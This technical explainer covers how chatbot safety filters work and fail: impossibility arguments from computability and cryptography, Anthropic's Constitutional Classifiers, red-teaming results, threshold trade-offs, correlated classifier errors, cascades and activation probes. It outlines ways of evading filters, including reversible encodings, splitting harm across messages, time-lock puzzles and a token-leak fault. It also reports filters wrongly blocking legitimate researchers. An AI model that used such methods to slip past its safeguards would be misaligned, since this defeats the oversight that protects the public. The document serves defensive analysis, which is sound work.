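2. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.
3. Therefore no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless.

Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, and point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice anyway. The theorem rules out a filter that makes no errors, but it allows one that makes only one kind of error. For example, a filter that blocks every program it can't verify never misses a harmful one, though it also blocks many useful ones.

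The second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It relies on reversible transformations, which change a text in such a way that someone who knows the method can restore the original:

1. The filter reads only the chatbot's reply.
2. If a text is forbidden, any reversible transformation of it is forbidden too, provided the recipient can undo it.
3. The chatbot can apply any reversible transformation that the user specifies.
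4. The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can undo.
5. Therefore the filter must either forbid every reply or permit every reply.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some reversible transformation produces it from a forbidden one. The user may know how to undo that transformation, so the filter should have forbidden the permitted text.

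Because its last step uses the word "may", the proof treats a reply as forbidden if there is even a remote possibility that it hides something. That standard forbids a note about the bakery's opening hours, since some transformation turns the note into the recipe for the house loaf. But a user would already need the recipe to write down that transformation. A transformation chosen without knowing the secret will usually produce text that doesn't look like an ordinary reply. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers would normally have to choose one this way. A filter can block text it can't interpret, though this will produce some false positives.

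The assumption that the filter reads only the reply is also easy to drop. Glukhov and colleagues say their theorem does not cover filters that read both the request and the reply. But their assumption about the chatbot's abilities has become more realistic. In 2023 they noted that models without tools for running code often made mistakes in this kind of exact work, and such tools are now common.

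Glukhov and colleagues' third argument is about harm spread over several messages:

1. Some harmful wholes consist of parts that are harmless and that a useful chatbot must be allowed to provide.
2. The filter judges each part without knowing about the others.
3. The user knows how to put the parts together.
4. Therefore the user can obtain the whole although the filter has made no mistake about any part.

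Of the three arguments, this one needs the weakest assumptions and is the hardest for a filter to overcome, because greater accuracy doesn't help. In the extreme case, even if a filter allows only two different replies, each reply sent can leak one bit of a secret. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character recipe would take 16,000 replies, and an operator who looks for patterns across requests would have a good chance of noticing.

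The argument matters less in practice if a user must already know almost everything about the whole to ask for the parts, because the chatbot then adds little. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and say that the risk has to be assessed case by case. They conclude that operators should treat the problem as one of security, controlling who may use what and monitoring users, instead of waiting for a perfect classifier.

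### What cryptography adds

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base their argument on cryptography. Their main theorem is about filters that screen requests before they reach the model. It uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation.

The best-known puzzle starts from a number $n$ that is the product of two large secret primes $p$ and $q$. To open it, one has to compute

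$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

for a given $r$. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in succession, and extra computers don't speed it up. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $t$ at a billion and an $n$ of 2,048 binary digits, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion. The argument then runs as follows:

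1. The filter does much less computation per request than the model it guards.
2. When the filter is in use, it can read requests but can't see inside the model.
3. The filter must accept nearly all innocent requests, and there is a large variety of them.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.
5. Therefore there is a model, and a way of generating requests that make it produce harmful replies, such that the filter can't distinguish those requests from innocent ones.

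Ball and colleagues construct the model in the conclusion for the purpose. It checks each request for a hidden puzzle, solves any it finds and follows the message inside. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the request looks harmless.

Two further theorems cover filters with any amount of computing power that cryptographers consider feasible. The constructed model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use to encrypt messages to it. These theorems rest on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with attackers.

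Ball and colleagues proved that for some models no fast filter works. This leaves open whether a good filter exists for any model now in use, so their conclusion that external filters can't make a model safe is stronger than what they proved. They admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real losses before. In 2016, for example, an attacker exploited one to take more than 60 million dollars from a programme on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a fair warning to anyone who runs a model of unknown origin, which might contain such a hidden mechanism. The warning is less relevant to a company that trained its own model and has no reason to think that the model decodes secret messages.

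The theorem also covers only filters on requests. The constructed model gives its harmful reply in plain language, so a filter on replies could catch it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for replies. They show that for any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's replies are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter does more computation than the model.

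The theorem depends on how Ball and colleagues define harm. Under their definition, nobody can recognise the harm in a reply without solving a puzzle that the filter cannot solve. Some real harms may resemble this. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers, where the damage appears only after someone carries out the plan. Dangerous instructions fit the definition less well. People have to understand the instructions to use them, and if an ordinary person can understand them, a filter with the same knowledge should be able to as well. The theorem therefore applies more to harm that nobody intended than to jailbreaks.

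The remaining assumption is that the filter must be weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model would have no reason to keep an untrusted model. Their paper's title expresses the same idea, that a judge must be about as capable as the system it judges. But recognising a harmful reply on a known subject may take much less ability than writing one. Their theorem doesn't exclude this for ordinary models and ordinary harms.

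Neither paper covers filters that read the guarded model's internals. Glukhov and colleagues doubted that such filters could come with guarantees, and activation probes have had mixed results on deliberately false replies, which supports their caution. Still, a probe reads the model's activations after the model has done the heavy computation, so it doesn't have to repeat that work. An outside filter lacks this advantage in the cryptographic argument.

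## Filtering a reply while it is being written

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services show each token as soon as it is written. An operator could check the complete reply before showing it, but the user would see nothing until the chatbot had finished. A streaming classifier avoids this delay by scoring the reply after every token and stopping it if the score crosses the threshold.

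A filter that runs while a reply is being written has to judge an unfinished text. Suppose the bakery's chatbot is thirty words into a bread recipe and has mentioned only flour, water and an oven. The recipe could be for the plain white loaf or the secret house loaf. If the filter stops the reply here, it will also stop most recipes for the white loaf. If it waits until the chatbot names the blend of flours, the customer will already have read one of the secret recipe's twelve details.

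False alarms also accumulate within a single reply, because every token gives the filter another chance to stop it wrongly. If the chance of a false alarm at any one token of a harmless reply is $f$, the chance of at least one in $T$ tokens is at most

$$T \times f$$

whether or not the errors are independent. At one in a million per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens has up to a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. For an AI agent that writes 100,000 tokens in the course of a task, the limit is 10%. The true figures are probably lower, because neighbouring scores depend on nearly the same text and tend to be wrong together. Still, an error rate of one in a thousand, which would be excellent for a filter that reads each reply once, guarantees nothing for a filter that scores the reply 1,000 times.

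### From written rules to training data

Constitutional Classifiers, a system that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2025, includes a streaming classifier. The system is named after the "constitution" from which its training starts, a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, one version forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry.

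A language model without safety training wrote requests covering these categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any refusals. To vary the examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased them and applied known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. They also added ordinary harmless text from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

Including examples based on the list of permitted content improved the filters' robustness by over 40%. These examples are all harmless, but they help catch attacks because developers set the threshold high enough to let most harmless requests through. If a classifier gives school chemistry a high score, the threshold has to be high too, which lets more attacks through.

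The researchers also got better results when they started from a raw language model than from one with safety training. They suspect that safety training gives a model an idea of harm that conflicts with the written rules. For example, a model that has learned to avoid all talk of explosives has to unlearn this if the rules cover only chemical weapons.

### Scoring an unfinished reply

The system has two filters. The input classifier reads the whole request before the chatbot answers, and the output classifier scores the reply as it appears. The output classifier doesn't see the request, so it could miss a reply that is harmful only in context. To address this, Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests for replies that can't be understood without the request. This is a practical answer to part of Glukhov and colleagues' argument about filters that read only replies.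 The system's 2026 successor reads the request and reply together.

The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, by predicting the next word after a question about the text. The output classifier instead uses an added component, called a value head, that converts the model's internal state at each token into a score. Predicting the next word was more accurate for both filters, but the researchers used the value head for replies because it made streaming simpler.

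During training, the output classifier learns to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. For a reply of $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, whose label $y$ is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\ p_{T'})$$

Here $p_{T'}$ is the score after the first $T'$ tokens. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is $-\ln p_{T'}$ for a harmful reply and $-\ln(1-p_{T'})$ for a harmless one, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ measures how well the model still predicts the next token. It discourages the classifier from overfitting its training examples, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

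The training loss compares the score for each partial reply with the label of the complete reply. If the chatbot goes on to reveal the house recipe, even the opening words "Here is how we bake it" are labeled harmful in training. Suppose 30 of 100 training replies with that opening are harmful. The loss for the opening is then smallest at a score of 0.3. The score is therefore an estimate of the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, so the filter can stop some replies before they reach the harmful part.

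The researchers then had to choose which score to train. They could use the current score at each token or the running maximum, the highest score so far. Take a harmless four-word reply with a brief spike at the second word:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Total cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.60 |
| Running maximum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.97 |

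At a threshold of 0.5, the filter stops this reply at the second word, so the low scores that follow come too late. The running maximum reflects this by counting the spike again at every later word, which nearly doubles the penalty. However, only the highest-scoring token then receives any correction, and this can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

$$p_{T'} = (1-\omega)\,s_{T'} + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} s_\tau$$

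where $s_{T'}$ is the current score. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1, which it reaches three quarters of the way through training.

### The bug-bounty test

To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to a bug-bounty programme, and estimate that 183 of them actively participated. The participants knew how the system was built. Their task was to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours of red-teaming is the low end of an estimate that ranges from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Even the low end may be too high, because it relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves.

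None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six to that standard. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a few hard questions were a large part of why no strategy counted as universal.

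The filters in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any commercial product. The result therefore shows what such filters can do when false alarms hardly matter. Participants also earned their reward for answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

The researchers replayed a random tenth of the participants' requests to measure what each filter contributed. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both filters. Even a model with no safeguards gave a successful answer to only about 16% of these requests, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters.

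One report at first seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. The output classifier had flagged the replies, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. That many tokens is roughly 100 words, enough for several of the bakery's twelve details. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this fault, because its verdicts were correct.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help a novice. Their simple model is a project of $N$ steps that must all succeed. Each step has a 95% chance of success with fully detailed instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail. An attacker as good as the best participant gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which gives a chance per step of

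$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The chance of finishing all 50 steps is 7.7% ($0.95^{50}$) with an unguarded model and 0.0002% ($0.77^{50}$) with the filters. The filters reduce the chance by a factor of about 36,000, and the researchers' simulation gives a median factor of 100,000.

The reduction depends heavily on assuming that the novice gets only one try at each step. If the novice gets three independent tries per step and can tell when a step has failed, the chance of finishing rises to 54% with the filters and 99% without them, so the filters reduce it by less than half. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices can recover from some errors and present the model only as an illustration.

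### A version for ordinary use

The later version was designed to avoid refusing nearly half of all requests, as the earlier one had. It covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 attacks built with techniques they had kept out of the training data. The chatbot refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them.

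In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Requests (including earlier messages and any documents) averaged 19,323 tokens and replies 607, so almost all the extra text to process was in the requests, and checking the replies took little computation.

The output classifier did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new technique changes the request but not necessarily the kind of reply, so only the input classifier was given something new. They also think that some of these techniques made the chatbot write worse replies, which looked more suspicious. Both explanations are reasons to check replies as well as requests.

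The main test used complete replies, so it could miss cases where the classifier stopped a reply too late. In a separate check on 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%. The researchers cut off each reply where the output classifier would have stopped it and had a language model judge whether the text before the cutoff was harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attacks. It may have judged some fragments harmless even if they contained a single crucial detail.

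In February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a type of attack that the bug bounty had failed to find.

### Choosing a threshold

Sharma and colleagues chose the later version's thresholds by trying many combinations for the two filters and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For instance, the filters could raise the false positive rate on harmless conversations of several messages by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

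An operator could also weigh the cost of each kind of error. Let $p$ be the probability that a text is harmful, $c_m$ the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Blocking the text has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_f$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$. Blocking is therefore better whenever

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block anything with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. When false alarms do less damage, the best threshold falls, and the filter can be stricter.

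This rule requires a score that matches the probability of harm, which many classifiers don't provide even on ordinary text. Attackers make the mismatch much worse. If they find harmful texts that score 0.0005, they will send those, and the probability that a text with that score is harmful will then be much higher than 0.0005.

The usual trade-off curve has the same weakness. It shows recall and the false positive rate at every possible threshold, but recall is an average over the attacks in a test set. Suppose two filters raise equally many false alarms, and the test set contains ten equally common types of attack. Filter A catches 99% of nine types and 50% of the tenth, for an average of 94.1%. Filter B catches 93% of every type. Filter A looks better on the curve, but an attacker who has discovered its weakness to the tenth type has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once in ten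 independent attempts, compared with 52% against filter B.

Lowering the threshold won't fix filter A if the harmful texts of the tenth type score close to zero. Average recall might rise because the filter catches more of the other nine types, but the attacker would still use the tenth, and ordinary users would have more false alarms. An operator who expects adaptive attackers should look at recall on the worst type of attack at each threshold, although the test set can't include types that nobody has thought of.

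A low threshold helps against attacks that can reduce a score only slightly. If an attack lowers a harmful text's score by at most 0.2, lowering the threshold by 0.2 ensures that the filter still catches any harmful text it would have caught without the attack. Anthropic uses a similar idea in the filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and that it made this margin larger than in any earlier release. An attack that shifts the verdict slightly then gets only requests within the margin past the filter, and these are unlikely to do harm.

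Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June into this minor category. The company was judging attacks on its own product, though it says US government researchers tested the safeguards and also found them very strong. A margin would do little against a search that can push the score almost to zero, as Gao's search did against a judge with public weights.

After researchers at Amazon reported a minor bypass of Anthropic's filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

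### Who bears the false alarms

Average refusal rates can hide large differences between users. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users work in a sensitive field and the filter wrongly blocks half of their requests. If all users send the same number of requests, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.5 percentage points, even though the chatbot has become much less useful to those people.

The later version of Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall but by 3.4 points in 1,000 real conversations about chemistry. The filters also wrongly blocked 1.5% of the harmless chemistry questions from a general test and 26% of those from a much harder one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. They conclude that the smaller ones did not understand enough chemistry.

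Claude Fable 5 exposed many more people to the same problem. When its filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user receives a notice. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Security researchers soon complained that it happened to them constantly. Bai (2026) reports in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team wrote that the model refused anything loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, thought the filters were reacting to keywords.

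People in other fields had similar complaints. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had triggered the filters, IlSoftware.it reports. These accounts come from individuals who had reason to be annoyed, so they don't establish how often the filters were wrong. But Anthropic had already said in its launch announcement that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". It promised to reduce the false positives.

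A false alarm does less harm if a weaker model answers than if the request is refused, which helps to justify a low threshold. The benefit is smaller when the user needs the stronger model's abilities, as professionals often do. Users also need to know when a filter has acted so that they can report its mistakes. At launch, Anthropic silently made Fable 5 less useful for research on advanced AI, and expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company ended the secrecy after a backlash from AI researchers and developers.

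Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions deliberately blocked so that people in other fields could use the model while work on the filter continued. In August, it reduced the false alarms in biology by retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company first rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and set out the permitted uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

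Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but better training examples can reduce both. It is less clear whether they did so here, because Anthropic gives a figure for false alarms but says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and ambiguous research.

### Vetted access for professionals

Some false alarms persist because the text alone doesn't show whether a request is legitimate. Companies hire security specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a specialist may send exactly the same request as a criminal. In its description of Fable 5's filters, Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It therefore blocks such requests for everyone until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

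Vetted access supplies the missing information by checking the user in advance. In the cost rule, a verified specialist's request has a lower probability $p$ of being harmful than the same request from a stranger, so the operator can let it through without changing the threshold for anyone else. Anthropic adopted vetted access for the next version of its model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only through programmes for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's is similar.

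People without vetted access still face more false alarms than users of weaker models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. An independent researcher or a student may struggle to prove that their work is legitimate.

Checking identities is also difficult. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Vetting can also reject an honest specialist or accept an attacker. An attacker who passes the check, or takes over the account of someone who did, faces looser filters on every later request.

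## Combining classifiers that make different mistakes

Retraining, a new threshold and vetted access all change how one filter treats a request. An operator can also add a second filter and hope that it catches what the first one misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of defence and "nobody says what a layer is worth". If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability

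$$\prod_i m_i$$

Two filters that each miss 5% of harmful replies would both miss only 0.25%. This joint miss rate falls quickly as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. Ten of them would all fail only once in ten billion cases.

But some texts are hard for every filter. Let $r$ be the correlation between two filters' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one filter gives no information about the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same texts. When both filters have the miss rate $p$,

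$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The added term is the covariance of two yes/no outcomes that each have variance $p(1-p)$. With $p = 5\%$ and $r = 0.5$, the filters jointly miss 2.6%, so the second filter roughly halves the misses instead of dividing them by twenty.

Even a weak correlation of $r = 0.1$ raises the two filters' joint miss rate to 0.7%, almost three times the independent figure. The effect is much larger for the ten techniques. If their chances of failure vary together according to a Beta distribution, and any two failures have a correlation of 0.1, all ten fail about once in 59,000 cases.

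An adaptive adversary makes this worse, because $r$ describes an average over test texts. Suppose 5% of harmful texts share a feature that makes each filter miss 90% of them, and each filter misses 0.5% of the rest. Each filter then misses about 5% of harmful texts overall, and about 4% get past both, even if the two filters err independently on any given text. An attacker who discovers the feature and uses it gets past both filters 81% of the time.

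### How strongly models' errors correlate

Nobody seems to have measured $r$ for the filters in a commercial system. In the *Coin Flip* audit, judges did much worse than usual on replies that the other judges had got wrong, which suggests that $r$ is high for judges. Other evidence comes from language models doing other tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. An operator who buys the two best classifiers from different companies may therefore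 find that their mistakes overlap more than expected.

These percentages can't be converted into $r$, because two classifiers with only two possible verdicts always agree when both are wrong. A third test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring $r$. They had twenty models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then correlated the models' deviations from human ratings. Their regression implies a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

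Both results probably overstate how many faults the models share. An unusual human rating or a surprising event makes every model look wrong, even if they share no faults. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for harm classifiers built from similar language models.

Building the classifiers separately doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a repeat of a classic experiment on whether independently written programs fail independently. Five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the programs shared many failures.

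Sometimes classifiers fail together because of something outside them. Adding more classifiers doesn't help if one configuration error can switch them all off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a gap in filtering that lasted about 11 months.

### When the attacker's judge resembles the filter

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker's own judge and the defender's filter. Suppose both descend from the same open language model, each misses 5% of harmful replies, and their misses correlate at 0.5. If the filter has missed a harmful reply, the chance that the judge misses it too is

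$$p + r(1-p) = 52.5\%$$

instead of 5%. A rival baker who relied on this judge would throw away about half of the stolen recipes that got through.

That happens to help the bakery, but the same 52.5% also helps the rival. When the judge misses a harmful reply, the filter probably will too, so the rival can test replies on the judge instead of the filter, as often as they like, without the bakery noticing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which inputs optimised to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure. A rival who can recognise the recipe without the judge's help keeps this advantage and avoids the drawback.

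A judge model related to the filter can also make the defender's tests understate how often the filter fails. If the bakery's filter misses 5% of the replies that contain the recipe, testers whose judge errs independently of the filter will report a miss rate of 4.75%, while testers with the related judge will report 2.4%, about half the true rate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general bias of this sort. LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own.

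### Reading the reply together with its request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its 2025 filters. The old output classifier did not receive the request, and in further tests attackers obtained replies that looked harmless on their own but were harmful when read with the request. They also got past the input classifier with requests whose parts each looked innocent.

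These attacks made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about 85%. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that damage the answers even less.

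One exchange classifier replaced both old filters. It assesses the request alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens with the request still in its context. If a customer names a blend of flours and the bakery's chatbot merely confirms it, the classifier has the information it needs to recognise the leak.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers took an input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and ran it on the reply as well as the input. Filtering took about 50% more compute because an even smaller model had previously checked replies. The new system checks replies with a larger model as well as more context, so some of its advantage over the old system may come from model size alone.

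An exchange classifier reads text that the attacker wrote directly, which is a weakness that an output-only classifier avoids. Using both kinds in one system would probably make the classifiers' mistakes more varied. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility but tested the exchange classifier on its own.

### Cascades save money but add misses

To reduce computation, the researchers first run a classifier that needs less of it. This classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. In this cascade, the first classifier can produce many false positives because it never blocks anything itself.

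The small classifier was about a third the size of the strong one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If reading an exchange with the strong classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, but a factor of 3 of that reduction came from a newer version of the strong classifier.

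A cascade blocks a text only if both classifiers flag it, so the attacker needs to fool only one of them, rather than both as with two filters that can each block. The table shows the share of harmful texts that get through when each classifier misses 5%.

| Correlation of misses | Either classifier can block | Both must flag (cascade) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
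| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Two classifiers that make different mistakes work well as independent barriers, but in a cascade they let more attacks through, because an attack succeeds if either classifier misses it. The remedy is to give the lightweight first classifier a very low threshold, so that it misses almost nothing and the stronger one can remove the false positives. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. This works for attacks that resemble the data, but an attacker can still bypass the stronger classifier by finding a text that the first one scores close to zero.

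### A probe inside the guarded model

The next version used an activation probe as the cheap classifier. While the guarded model writes token $t$, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds everything up:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations from all layers, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters. The output $z_t$ is a logit, and the probability of harm is $1/(1+e^{-z_t})$. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and negative logits mean lower probabilities. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses existing activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

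The researchers averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training to prevent false alarms from isolated high scores. If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 4, the one high token alone would imply a 98% probability of harm, while the average, −2.6, implies 7%. In operation, the probe uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

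They also changed the training loss. Each token's loss counts in proportion to how harmful the probe rates the text at that point:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\ \bar p_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed logit, $\bar p_t$ the corresponding probability, $y$ the label of the complete exchange and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ the binary cross-entropy. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Take a reply with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 4 at three points.

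| Label of the complete exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

Suppose the probe rates the opening of an exchange harmless, then its score spikes at the end. If the exchange is harmful, the spike is correct, and the softmax weights hardly penalise the low score at the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the spike would have cut off a legitimate reply, and the penalty nearly triples. Unlike the 2025 output classifier, the probe can rate an innocent opening harmless and raise its score only when the harm appears.

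Waiting could let more text reach the user before the filter acts. Cunningham and colleagues could not measure this effect in their tests on stored attacks, because they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that counting this way may understate the attack success rate.

Roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe on about 7,000 such exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. The probe stopped more attacks than the low-compute external classifier and almost as many as the strong one, now based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

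### Why the probe errs differently

An external classifier has to interpret text on its own, so a small one may miss the meaning of a disguised request that the larger guarded model can interpret. The guarded model must interpret the request to give a useful answer, and its activations should then contain traces of the meaning that the probe can detect.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a filter can miss disguised content. The filter may never represent the content internally, or it may represent it and still return "safe". More safety training can correct the wrong verdict, but it can't be expected to fix a filter that doesn't represent the content. In that case, a probe on the guarded model may help.

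Combining classifiers helps less when the training labels are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on a quarter of the exchanges they had used for the external classifiers. The labels came from another classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If those labels mark a dangerous subject as harmless, the probe will learn the same mistake.

On attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the strong external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This alone is weak evidence that the probe makes different mistakes, because random noise in its scores would also lower the correlation. But noise would not improve a combined classifier, and averaging the probe's logits with the strong classifier's cut the attack success rate substantially, while averaging two external classifiers gave only a modest gain. The researchers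 chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure the result, which makes every pair look better than it should. For the probe and the strong classifier, though, equal weights were already close to the best.

Anthropic adds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. This is plausible, but the red-teaming did not test it separately, because participants attacked the complete system from outside.

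### The final system

In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

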